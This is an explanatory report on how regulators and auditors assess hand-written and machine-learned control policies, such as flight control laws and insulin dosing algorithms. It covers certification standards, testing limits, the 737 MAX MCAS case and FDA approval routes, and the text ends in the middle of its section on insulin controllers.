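# Auditing hand-written and learned control policies in aviation, medicine, driving and trading

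## What does it mean to audit a control policy, and what changes when the policy is learned?

A control policy is the part of an automated system that turns what the system senses and has stored in memory into its next action. An airliner's flight control law converts the pilot's stick movements and the aircraft's speed into movements of the control surfaces. The dosing algorithm in an insulin pump converts glucose readings into doses. A self-driving car's planner sets steering and braking, and a trading algorithm turns market prices into orders. In all four domains a wrong action can do serious damage, so outsiders as well as sellers want to check the policy.

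A policy is hand-specified when people write its behaviour as rules, equations or code derived from requirements. A learned policy gets its behaviour from data or from trial and error. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper on machine learning describes the main ways of setting those weights. In supervised learning, an algorithm compares the model's output with a labelled right answer and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. In reinforcement learning, the model acts in an environment, usually a simulator, and the algorithm adjusts the weights according to rewards and penalties. Developers accept the extra difficulty of learned policies because rules for some tasks are hard to write. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*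 (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) gives perception in poor visibility and the prediction of optimal flight paths as examples.

Certification is a decision by a regulator or an approved body, made before use, that a product meets the rules. Some regimes have no such step. An audit is an examination that can take place before approval, after an update or after a crash. It needs a stated set of conditions to examine the policy against, which engineers call the operational design domain (ODD). For a car, this might be motorways in daylight, below a certain speed. Road-vehicle engineers usually build an ODD from scenarios. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) proposes building it from the parameters of the data instead, which suits a policy learned from data.

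Auditability, as the word is used from here on, means how far an outsider can answer four questions about a policy:

1. Does each behaviour trace to a requirement?
2. Can behaviour be bounded in untested situations?
3. Can a past action be reconstructed and explained?
4. Can changes be controlled?

A policy can do well on all four and still be bad. If an auditor can easily see that a policy contains a dangerous rule, the policy is auditable but should not be used.

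### One task, written and learned

For example, a pilot selects 10,000 feet on an altitude-hold controller, which commands a climb or descent rate that other equipment carries out. The controller must return the aircraft to within 50 feet of the selected altitude after any drift, and must never command more than 500 feet per minute up or down. A crude hand-written version needs three rules.

1. If the aircraft is more than 50 feet too low, command a climb of 500 feet per minute.
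2. If it is more than 50 feet too high, command a descent of 500 feet per minute.
3. Otherwise, command level flight.

The learned version is a network that feeds two inputs, the altitude error and the current vertical speed, into sixteen units. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive or zero if it is not. A final unit combines the sixteen outputs into a commanded rate. The network consists of 65 numbers, which a training algorithm adjusted until the commanded rate matched recordings of good pilots holding altitude. It probably flies more smoothly than the three rules, because it can ease off before it reaches the target.

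Tracing suffers most when the policy is learned. In the hand-written rules, the 50 and the 500 come directly from the requirement, and an auditor can also work backwards to confirm that every rule has a reason. In the network, the requirement influenced the choice of recordings and the measure of error, but training set the numbers, so nobody can say which part of the requirement the thirty-seventh number serves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, makes the same point about larger systems in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* of July 2024. In conventional engineering, the FAA writes, a designer derives each lower-level requirement from the one above and can justify the step. With a learned implementation, "those links are broken", because the lowest-level requirements are the trained algorithm itself. EASA (2026) told a conference of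 Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process behind it, so an auditor has to examine those. For the altitude network, that means asking whether the recordings include turbulence or a heavily loaded aircraft.

Bounding the command is also harder for a network, and how much harder depends on the network's size. The three rules can produce only three commands, whatever the altimeter reads. They can still be unsafe, because if the altimeter sticks at 9,900 feet they keep commanding a climb, but an auditor can discover this without flying anything. The network's output can take any value, and a good result at errors of 100 and 200 feet does not guarantee one at 150. Far outside the training data, at an error of 3,000 feet for example, the output continues along a slope that no recording tested, and it may exceed 500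 feet per minute. With patience, an auditor can still bound the output of a network this small. Each of the sixteen units draws one line across the plane of the two inputs, and sixteen lines cut a plane into at most 137 pieces. Within each piece the output is a linear formula, so the auditor can calculate its largest value over any stated range of inputs. If a camera image replaces the two inputs, there are too many pieces to list. For both the rules and the network, the auditor also needs a model of the aircraft to bound where it goes.

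Auditing a past action means reconstructing it and explaining it. If a recorder stored the inputs and the software version, an investigator can rerun either controller, hand-written or learned, and get the same command. The hand-written controller's command is easier to explain, because "Rule 1 applied because the aircraft was 62 feet low" is a reason that a pilot or a court can use. The equivalent for the network is a page of multiplications that is complete and correct but doesn't help a reader understand why the command was 340 feet per minute and not 300. EASA similarly notes that details of a model's inner workings may help its developer but mean nothing to the person using it.

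A frozen network, one whose training stopped before release, is in most respects as easy to put under change control as code. Developers can give the file containing its 65 numbers a version number, compute a digital fingerprint of it, lock it and restore last year's copy. But a change to the network can affect much more of its behaviour. If an engineer lowers the threshold in the second rule from 50 feet to 40, the behaviour changes only when the aircraft is between 40 and 50 feet too high, so a tester knows which cases to check. Retraining the network to fix the same fault can change all 65 numbers, and therefore the behaviour at every altitude error. An auditor can tell that the file has changed, but has to test everything again to find out how the behaviour has changed.

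### Learned, still learning, random

People arguing about learned policies often conflate three properties: whether people or data determine the policy's behaviour, whether that behaviour keeps changing while the policy is in use, and whether each action is partly random.

The FAA distinguishes "learned AI", which trains before release and stays static in operation, from "learning AI", which continues to adapt while in use. Nobody can approve each version of a learning AI, so the assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats learning AI as a research topic and a lower priority. A manufacturer that collects data from its fleet, retrains at headquarters and ships a new network every month still has a learned policy, and each release needs a new round of assurance. A hand-specified policy can also change in service, which makes change control difficult even without machine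 learning. For example, if the altitude controller had a fourth rule, "after three overshoots in a row, halve the climb rate", its behaviour next month would depend on what happens this month, although a person wrote every line.

Both hand-written and learned policies can be random or deterministic. A programmer may write a trading algorithm that randomly varies the timing of its orders so that rivals cannot anticipate them. The frozen altitude network always gives the same output for the same inputs, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. Its training did involve chance, because training typically starts from random weights and shuffles the data. Two training runs on the same recordings will therefore produce somewhat different networks, each of them repeatable. EASA's concept paper refers carefully to the "stochastic origin" of such models. The FAA's roadmap refers more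 loosely in one place to "the stochastic nature of AI", although it earlier describes learned implementations as fixed and deterministic, which is correct for a frozen controller. The distinction matters to an investigator, who can replay a deterministic policy from its inputs alone but also needs a log of the random draws to replay a random one.

The line between written and learned policies is blurred. Engineers can write an equation for how the aircraft responds to commands, and assign a penalty to each foot of altitude error and each abrupt change of pitch. A computer then calculates the command with the lowest penalty for every combination of altitude error and vertical speed, and stores the results in a table. No one writes the entries by hand or fits them to examples of good flying. Engineers built ACAS X, the newer family of airborne collision-avoidance systems, in broadly this way,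 by optimising against a probabilistic model of aircraft encounters. The FAA's roadmap nonetheless classifies it as machine learning. For an audit, the label matters less than what can be traced. The model and the penalties are short enough to read and argue about, and anyone can rerun the optimisation to check the table, but the individual entries are as hard to justify one by one as the weights of a network. Conversely, the three rules would be partly learned but still perfectly readable if a computer had chosen the 50-foot threshold by fitting it to flight data.

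### Why testing cannot carry the burden

If a network's weights are unreadable, testing alone is an impractical way to audit it, because it would take too many tests to satisfy everyone.

It makes sense to give a failure rate even to a deterministic controller, as Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), a NASA paper. Software does not wear out, and its faults are there from the first day. But its inputs from the world arrive more or less at random, so the faults cause failures at random, and a failure rate describes how often.

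Suppose, then, that a controller fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. It survives one trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has watched n trials without a failure wants to know how large p could still be. By the usual convention the tester rejects any p that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The upper bound is therefore the p that solves

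(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting zero complications in any series of more than 30 patients. A hundred operations without a death are compatible with a true death rate of up to 3%.

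If the target is one failure in a billion flight hours and each hour counts as a trial, the tester needs 3/n to be no more than one in a billion, which requires three billion hours without a failure. That would take one aircraft flying day and night about 342,000 years, or a thousand aircraft about 342 years. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the required test grows by more than half. Repairing the fault would also create a new version with no record of its own.

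Butler and Finelli used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, and calculated that the average wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years for a single unit and 114 years for ten thousand. As a shortcut, they also plotted how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs and extended the trend line. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third bug alone would take some 340,000 years of testing.

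Faster testing helps in some cases. In Butler and Finelli's calculations, a system that receives one input a day needs only 1.3 years of testing if each input can be checked in a tenth of a second. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that rate saves no time. Cheap computing has since made very large simulated tests possible, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledged in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but they added that the doubt then moves to the simulator and to the program that marks each run as a pass or a fail. Simulated hours may also not be independent of one another. A million hours of calm cruising amount to far fewer than a million trials, and none of them shows how the controller would handle a thunderstorm. The bound holds only for conditions like those in the test, which is one reason the ODD matters so much.

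Testing is still useful. To support a target of one failure in 10,000 hours, testers need 30,000 hours without a failure, which ten test rigs can complete in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who took their earlier work to set a fixed numerical limit for all software, because what testers can show depends on the system and the budget. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all of them.

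The rule of three applies equally to a controller with three rules and a network with 65 weights, but the two differ in the evidence available beyond testing. An auditor can read the hand-specified controller, trace it and reason about how it would behave at altitudes that no one has flown. For the network, much of that evidence is missing or takes far more work to produce, so the audit relies more on tests, which cannot provide enough evidence on their own.

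Hand-specified software was never proven to meet its reliability targets either. Littlewood and Strigini were originally complaining, in the early 1990s, about ordinary flight software, whose standards required good engineering practice because nobody could demonstrate that the software met the target. Strigini (2025) recalls Littlewood asking in the 1980s how Airbus could claim that its computer-controlled aircraft had met a one-in-a-billion requirement. Strigini also grants that scheduled air travel has been remarkably safe.

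## How is flight software certified, and where does a neural network break the process?

Nobody can test flight software for long enough to show that it fails at most once in a billion hours, so regulators check how carefully the developer built it. Most airborne software goes through DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in December 2011 and that Europe uses as ED-12C. The standard lists objectives instead of setting a failure rate for software, and the developer has to give the regulator evidence for each objective that applies.

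Before anyone writes code, safety engineers list the aircraft's functions and work out what would happen in each phase of flight if one stopped or went wrong without anyone noticing. The worst outcome sets the assurance level. If the altitude-hold controller described earlier stopped, the pilot would take over, which is a minor problem. If it commanded a descent close to the ground and nothing else on the aircraft would prevent a crash, the failure would be catastrophic, so the controller belongs at level A.

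| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, checked independently | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Statement, decision and modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

An independent check is one made by someone other than the author. In the table, the number of objectives drops most between levels C and D, from 62 to 26. At level D, a developer mainly has to show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements. At level C and above, the developer also has to account for what is inside the program.

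Engineers do that accounting through requirements. They start with what the aircraft must do ("hold the selected altitude to within 50 feet") and write high-level requirements for the software. From these they write low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to turn into code without needing more information. Reviewers follow the links down to check that nothing was left out, and up to check that nothing was added. Sometimes engineers need a requirement that doesn't come from a higher-level one, such as "ignore altimeter readings more than a fifth of a second old". They send these derived requirements back to the safety engineers, because each one might create a hazard that the original assessment missed.

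Testers then write tests from the requirements, not the code, and include inputs outside the normal range. As the tests run, a tool records structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code they execute.

### Three lines of code and one layer of a network

Suppose the altitude controller should command a climb only if the pilot has engaged it, and only if the aircraft is too low or the pilot has requested a climb:

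```
rate = 0
if engaged and (too_low or climb_requested):
    rate = 500
```

Four tests are enough for level A.

| Test | engaged | too_low | climb_requested | Correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | 500 |
| 2 | yes | no | no | 0 |
| 3 | no | yes | no | 0 |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | 500 |

Test 1 runs every line, so it achieves statement coverage on its own. Tests 1 and 2 together achieve decision coverage, which requires the whole condition to be true at least once and false at least once. But if the programmer had forgotten the word "engaged", the code would still pass both tests, and the controller would command climbs while switched off.

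Modified condition/decision coverage closes this gap by requiring the tester to show that each part of the condition can change the result while the other parts stay the same. Tests 1 and 3 do this for "engaged", tests 1 and 2 for "too_low", and tests 2 and 4 for "climb_requested". Test 3 exposes the forgotten word. A condition with n parts needs at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination would take 2ⁿ. For ten parts, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

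Measuring coverage also reveals code that should not be there. If a programmer left in a debugging line that commands a descent at exactly 7,777 feet, tests written from the requirements would probably not run it. The coverage tool would report that the line had not run, and the developer would have to remove it or justify it.

Here is the layer of sixteen units from the learned controller:

```
for i = 1 to 16:
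    s = b[i] + w[i,1]*error + w[i,2]*speed
    h[i] = max(0, s)
```

One test, with almost any altitude error and vertical speed, runs every line. The only visible decision is whether to repeat the loop, and the test covers both outcomes. The code has no compound conditions. If the compiler turns "max" into a branch, a single input will usually make some of the sixteen sums positive and others negative, which covers both sides of the branch. Bezzecchi and colleagues also point out that, for neural networks in general, one test case can yield 100% coverage.

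Replacing the 48 numbers in w and b with random ones makes the controller useless, but its coverage is still 100%. Training changes these numbers, not the code, so line and branch coverage cannot distinguish a good network from a random one.

A tester could instead count the patterns of units that are on or off. The small altitude network has at most 137 patterns, but a network with 32 such units could have up to 4.3 billion. Even when the number is manageable, no pattern corresponds to a requirement. Coverage is meant to show whether a test is missing or the software does something that nobody asked for, but when a tester finds a pattern that no test has triggered, they cannot tell which is the case.

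### Europe's answer: assure the learning

EASA wants evidence about the data and the training to replace the missing links, an approach it calls learning assurance. Conventional aviation projects follow a V, in which engineers break requirements into smaller pieces on the way down, then test the pieces and finally the whole on the way up. EASA adds a second V for the data and the model, which makes a W. A 2021 report by EASA and the company Daedalean lists steps including management of the learning process, training, and verification of the model that will run on board.

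1. Engineers turn the requirement into requirements on the data: which altitude errors, aircraft weights and levels of turbulence the recordings must include, and how accurate they must be.
2. They collect the recordings and divide them into sets for training, for tuning and for a final test.
3. They choose the network's size and its measure of error, train it, and check the result on the recordings they held back.
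4. They convert the network into the form that runs on the aircraft's computer, which may store numbers with fewer digits, and show that its behaviour has not degraded.
5. They test the finished controller against the original limits of 50 feet and 500 feet per minute.

An auditor can trace a given version of the network back to its recordings, and the recordings back to the stated operating conditions. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a 2026 blog post on EASA's newest concept paper, reports that the agency calls the operational design domain a "proxy" for traceability. The word is fair because, as the post explains, the developer shows that an output arose inside the declared boundaries, which is weaker than showing that a particular rule produced it.

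Two kinds of evidence carry most of the weight. Generalisation means that the network performs on new cases about as well as on those it trained on, and EASA wants developers to put a number on it. Suppose testers draw n independent examples from real operating conditions, and the network makes an unacceptable error on a share f of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the chance that the true share exceeds f by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting that chance to 5% and solving for ε gives an upper bound on the true share of

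f + √(ln 20 / 2n)

With 10,000 examples the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so a network that failed on 1% of the test cases could have a true failure rate as high as 2.2%. Shrinking the margin to one in a million would take about 1.5 trillion examples. Sharper formulas for rare errors also require independent examples from the right conditions, which is why EASA puts so much effort into the data.

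Robustness means that a small change in the input does not cause a large change in the output. Formally, for every input within a distance ε of a given input, the output must stay within δ of its original value. For example, engineers might require that 5 feet of altimeter noise never change the command by more than 25 feet per minute. This requirement is useful but limited, because a network whose outputs are stable but wrong also meets it.

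EASA does not yet accept this evidence for the most dangerous functions. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will at first accept only networks that learned offline from labelled examples, and none at level A or B. A developer also cannot claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German aerospace centre DLR, points out that EASA sets objectives for developers but has issued no guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them.

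None of this is binding law yet. On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it says is "in response to" the EU AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the framework includes supervised and unsupervised learning (the latter finds patterns in unlabelled data), and leaves reinforcement learning, knowledge-based, hybrid and generative systems for later. "Hybrid" here, as Waller uses it in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, means techniques that mix machine learning with logical reasoning, not a network with a separate safety monitor around it.

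The proposal leaves out reinforcement learning, which is a large omission for control policies. It would cover the altitude network that learned by copying recordings of good pilots, but not the same network, with the same 65 adjustable numbers, if it had learned by trial and error in a simulator.

EASA promised a second proposal in 2026 that would apply the general framework to the individual areas of aviation. On 10 September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet published this proposal or its responses to comments on the first one, for which the comment period had closed in March.

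EASA's guidance has moved faster than its rulemaking. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper in June 2026, with comments open until 12 August. It covers reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which a human may supervise from a distance or not at all. Symbolic AI reasons over an explicit store of facts and logic. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains that EASA treats it separately from hand-written software because the reasoning engine draws inferences that nobody wrote down.

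The same draft contains a bigger change to what regulators require of developers. Regulators have traditionally considered only the harm a failure could do. EASA now proposes that a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could be assigned an assurance level one step lower, though never where a failure would be catastrophic. Regulators would then also consider the safety lost by not using a learned system. However, they would be requiring less evidence because of a predicted benefit, and that prediction would itself need good evidence.

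### The American answer: one project at a time

The FAA has no equivalent framework. Its roadmap prioritises frozen "learned" systems over those that keep learning in service, and starts from existing rules. These rules require equipment to perform its intended function without unacceptable failures, and the FAA expects them to be adequate for learned AI. It considers the more detailed guidance on software and hardware inadequate, partly because engineers may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour, let alone list it in a failure analysis. By contrast, the UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* finds the current specifications for small aeroplanes themselves inadequate for machine learning.

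The practical difference may be smaller than it sounds. A rule as general as "performs its intended function" can accommodate almost anything, so the real decision is made in issue papers, the documents in which the FAA and an applicant agree on the evidence for a particular project. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an issue paper for Collins Aerospace, which replaced a computationally heavy algorithm with a compact network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function is at level D. Collins described the network, its operating conditions and its training data, and supplied test results. The FAA approved the method of compliance.

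The FAA hopes to work up from such cases to higher levels. But the objectives that cause trouble for a neural network, structural coverage and verification of low-level requirements, apply only from level C up, so a network at level D does not have to meet them. Success at level D shows that the FAA can judge data and test results, but gives little reason to think that the same evidence would be enough at level C or above.

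Paul, Prince and colleagues (July 2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, examined a hypothetical system at DAL A, the highest design assurance level. The FAA sponsored the report, but it is not FAA policy. The aircraft has cameras on its nose and both wings. Each camera feeds a neural network that estimates how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and at what angle it is pointing. A flight management system compares the three estimates and steers the aircraft after touchdown.

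Their argument uses the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative for software that existing standards do not suit. An applicant has to argue that a product has three properties:

- Intent: the requirements correctly and completely capture what people want from the product.
- Correctness: the product meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
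- Innocuity: any part of the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is the hard property to show for a neural network, because nobody can point to the surplus part of one. In ordinary code, tracing and coverage would turn up the stray line about 7,777 feet. Paul and colleagues therefore propose an indirect argument. Engineers list every failure of the network component that could contribute to an unacceptable effect, then show that a requirement deals with each one, either in the component itself or in the equipment that receives its output. If they succeed, no part of the network can cause an unacceptable effect, whatever that part is for. The argument holds only if the list is complete. Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove in real-world environments, and they did not attempt a full list for the runway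 system.

The evidence was limited to a small existing network and a public set of flight-simulator images showing one type of aircraft on one runway. Preprocessing had shrunk each image to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels. The network was trained on 179,327 images from mornings, afternoons, nights and overcast days, and tested on another 26,396. Its average squared error at night was four to six times as large as in the other conditions. That figure combines errors in position and heading, so it doesn't give a distance from the centreline, and none of the example requirements specifies how accurate the estimates must be.

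Even if the network had made no unacceptable error on any test image and the images were independent, the rule of three would only put its error rate below about one in 8,800 images. The images are not independent, because the simulator took one every second as the aircraft moved. They also all came from a camera on the right wing, while the imagined aircraft has two more cameras elsewhere.

The researchers assumed the rest. They assigned level A for the purposes of research. They also assumed that other engineers would separately verify the preprocessing, and that the flight management system would meet their requirement to raise an alarm when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. But if the three networks learned from similar images, they could all misread the same dark runway in the same way, and no alarm would sound. Paul and colleagues leave open how to define an abnormal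 image for the filter in front of each network, and how to give a network a failure probability like those engineers have for sensors. They have produced a good specification of the case an applicant would have to make, but most of the proof is still missing.

The industry's own standard would not help such an applicant. A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE has been writing the guidance, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. In the draft presented to the FAA in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition covers only frozen models from supervised learning, and only when the hazard assessment assigns level C or lower. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the draft as due on 31 December 2026. An analysis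 of what reinforcement learning would need is due in June 2027.

### A hand-written policy that passed

The conventional certification process can also fail when no neural network is involved, as the Boeing 737 MAX shows. Its flight controls included MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which contained no machine learning. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward than on older 737s, changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When a sensor reported a high angle with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. False sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

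MCAS did what its requirements specified. A tester could have exercised every branch and a reviewer could have traced every line without finding anything wrong, because the mistakes were in the requirements.

The most important problem was in the hazard assessment. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. That grade allows a design to depend on a single sensor, as MCAS did. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counter the activation within about four seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to do so in a 2012 simulator session and had judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the false sensor reading, which in the accidents set off several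 other warnings that the crews had to make sense of at the same time.

Boeing also changed MCAS during development. The original version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and acted only if the g-force was also high. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of international regulators, concluded in 2019 that MCAS had never been evaluated as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents, and that the FAA had received information about it in fragments.

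In the runway report's terms, MCAS had correctness but lacked intent. Learning the policy from data would not have fixed this, because someone would still have had to decide how bad a false activation could be and how quickly pilots would react. But the repair shows why readable rules are useful. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts once per event, and never so strongly that the pilots cannot overcome it with the control column. Outsiders could read, debate and test each of these changes. If MCAS had been a neural network, Boeing could have retrained it on examples of faulty sensors, but could not have shown which part of the network corrected the fault.

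### The four audit questions in aviation

In hand-specified software at levels A to C, each behaviour can be traced from a requirement, through low-level requirements, to the code. For a neural network, the trace stops at the training data and the declared operating conditions. In both cases, an auditor who starts from the requirements inherits any errors in them, so the hazard assessment deserves at least as much suspicion as the code.

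Even for hand-written code, DO-178C does not strictly bound behaviour in untested situations. Full coverage shows that tests have reached every branch, but not that every value passing through it is safe. Auditors fill this gap by reading the code. A neural network has little that they can read, and the generalisation bounds that EASA wants are averages over the expected conditions, so a network can satisfy them and still be badly wrong in a rare situation.

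Past actions are the easiest to audit, if someone recorded the inputs. Flight recorders let investigators of the MAX crashes see the repeated nose-down commands and match them to the false sensor readings. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's guidance includes recording data for accident investigation and routine monitoring. For the runway network, an exact replay would require only 128 brightness values per image, although investigators would also want the original picture in case the preprocessing was at fault. Explaining the network's output would depend on techniques such as heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the output.

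Change control is strict on paper for both kinds of policy. The FAA accepts that having to assure every new version of a learned system limits how often a manufacturer can update it. EASA also wants a new impact analysis if the onboard computer changes but the network does not. With hand-written code, engineers can trace which requirements and tests a change affects, and repeat only the affected work. They cannot do this after retraining a network. The paperwork can fail for either kind of policy. The MCAS change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees was easy to see in the design, but the people responsible for judging the risk did not get a full account of it.

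## How do medical device regulators approve fixed and learned dosing algorithms?

Medical regulators focus more on how patients fare, and less on how software arrives at its output, than aviation regulators do, because doctors can test an insulin controller on a few hundred volunteers and measure the results. A similar trial can't practically show that a flight controller fails less than once in a billion hours. A neural network fits the medical process more easily than it fits DO-178C, because a good trial result counts as evidence whether the policy is hand-written or learned.

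People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin can cause acids to build up in their blood, a dangerous condition called diabetic ketoacidosis, and too much can lower their glucose enough to cause seizures, unconsciousness or death. An automated insulin delivery system has a sensor under the skin that measures glucose every few minutes, a pump, and a controller that sets the pump's doses, most of which nobody checks in advance.

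### Routes to the American market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most class III devices, the riskiest, need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show with its own evidence that the device is safe and effective. For many class II devices, the FDA sets "special controls", conditions that every device of that type must meet. The maker of a class II device usually seeks 510(k) clearance by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already on sale.

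A new type of device has no predicate, and the law puts it in class III automatically, however low its risk. Its maker can file a De Novo request, arguing that special controls are enough to justify a lower class. If the FDA agrees, the device becomes a predicate for later ones. Tandem Diabetes Care took this route with its Control-IQ software. Healio's *FDA authorizes marketing of first interoperable insulin dosing controller* (2019) reported that the FDA had previously approved automatic dosing software only as part of a single fixed system in class III. Control-IQ was the first controller designed to work with a choice of compatible sensors and pumps. The FDA put it in class II in December 2019, which opened the 510(k) route to its competitors.

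It might be hard to show that a learned controller is substantially equivalent to its predicate, the existing device it is compared with. The law allows a device to use different technology from its predicate only if this raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A maker could argue that every controller raises the same question of whether patients get the right dose. A reviewer could reply that the quality of the training data raises a different question, and the maker would then need a De Novo request or premarket approval.

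### What the maker has to document

Under ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, the maker lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, adds controls, checks that they work, and keeps monitoring the device after it goes on sale. For example, a faulty sensor might report 250 mg/dL when the patient's glucose is 90, and the controller would then give insulin that the patient does not need. The maker might cap the dose and add an alarm, then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable by criteria that ISO 14971 leaves the maker to define.

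IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle. The maker puts its software in class A if a failure could not injure anyone, B if it could cause a minor injury, and C if it could cause serious injury or death. The maker has to assume that the software will fail, so it doesn't need to estimate a failure rate that nobody can measure. A dosing controller belongs in class C unless something outside the software reduces the risk. For class C, the maker needs a detailed design for each unit of the software as well as requirements, an architecture and tests. IEC 62304 has no equivalent of the structural coverage that DO-178C requires. Structural coverage would be meaningless for a neural network, but its absence means that developers of hand-written controllers can skip a useful test.

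The special controls are more specific to insulin. According to the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), the maker must provide:

- clinical data that represent the intended users and, if the FDA thinks it necessary, further data from after the launch;
- an analysis that traces every hazard to a control, and shows that the control works in the final design;
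- evidence that treatment stays safe when a connection drops or data arrive outside the expected limits;
- a stored record of commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections;
- a safe way to update the software.

The controller must also use only sensors and pumps that the FDA has cleared for this purpose, unless the agency accepts an alternative. None of these conditions restricts how the software calculates a dose. FDA reviewers trace each hazard to the measure that controls it, rather than tracing each requirement down to the code as aviation auditors do. A maker could trace the hazard "too much insulin" to a dose cap and test the cap thoroughly without explaining any of the weights in the neural network that calculates the dose.

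The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers all devices that adjust treatment from measurements of the patient's body, such as ventilators and anaesthesia machines, and gives some advice on the calculation. It distinguishes controllers built on a mathematical model of the body, controllers that follow a table of clinical rules, and controllers that use machine learning. For hand-written rules, the FDA cautions that if a clinical study used a fixed table to adjust an infusion once an hour, and the device applies the same table more often, the maker should consider how the faster updates could affect safety and performance. For machine learning, the FDA wants a description of the model, the training process, and how the maker divided the data and matched them to the intended patients. But the agency states that it is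 not giving specific recommendations on machine learning, and asks makers to discuss their test plans with it individually, much as the FAA does through issue papers.

### How the controllers choose a dose

Medtronic's systems use a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a design that engineers have used in factories for about a century. It adds up a correction for how far glucose is from the target, one for how long it has been away, and one for how fast it is moving:

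insulin rate = basal + K₁ × error + K₂ × accumulated error + K₃ × rate of change

"Basal" is the steady background rate the patient needs between meals. Suppose it is 1 unit an hour, the target is 110 mg/dL, and glucose is at 170 and rising by 2 mg/dL a minute. With K₁ = 0.01 and K₃ = 0.2, the error adds 0.6 units an hour and the rise adds 0.4. If glucose has only just left the target, the accumulated error is close to zero and the pump delivers 2 units an hour. Medtronic's version also subtracts an allowance for insulin that is still working, because injected insulin acts for several hours and a plain PID controller would keep adding more.

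A model-predictive controller, such as the one in Insulet's Omnipod 5, uses equations that describe how insulin and food change glucose. Every five minutes it predicts the results of many possible sequences of doses, gives each sequence a penalty for glucose outside the target and for large doses, and picks the one with the lowest penalty. It delivers only the first dose in the sequence, then repeats the calculation with a new sensor reading.

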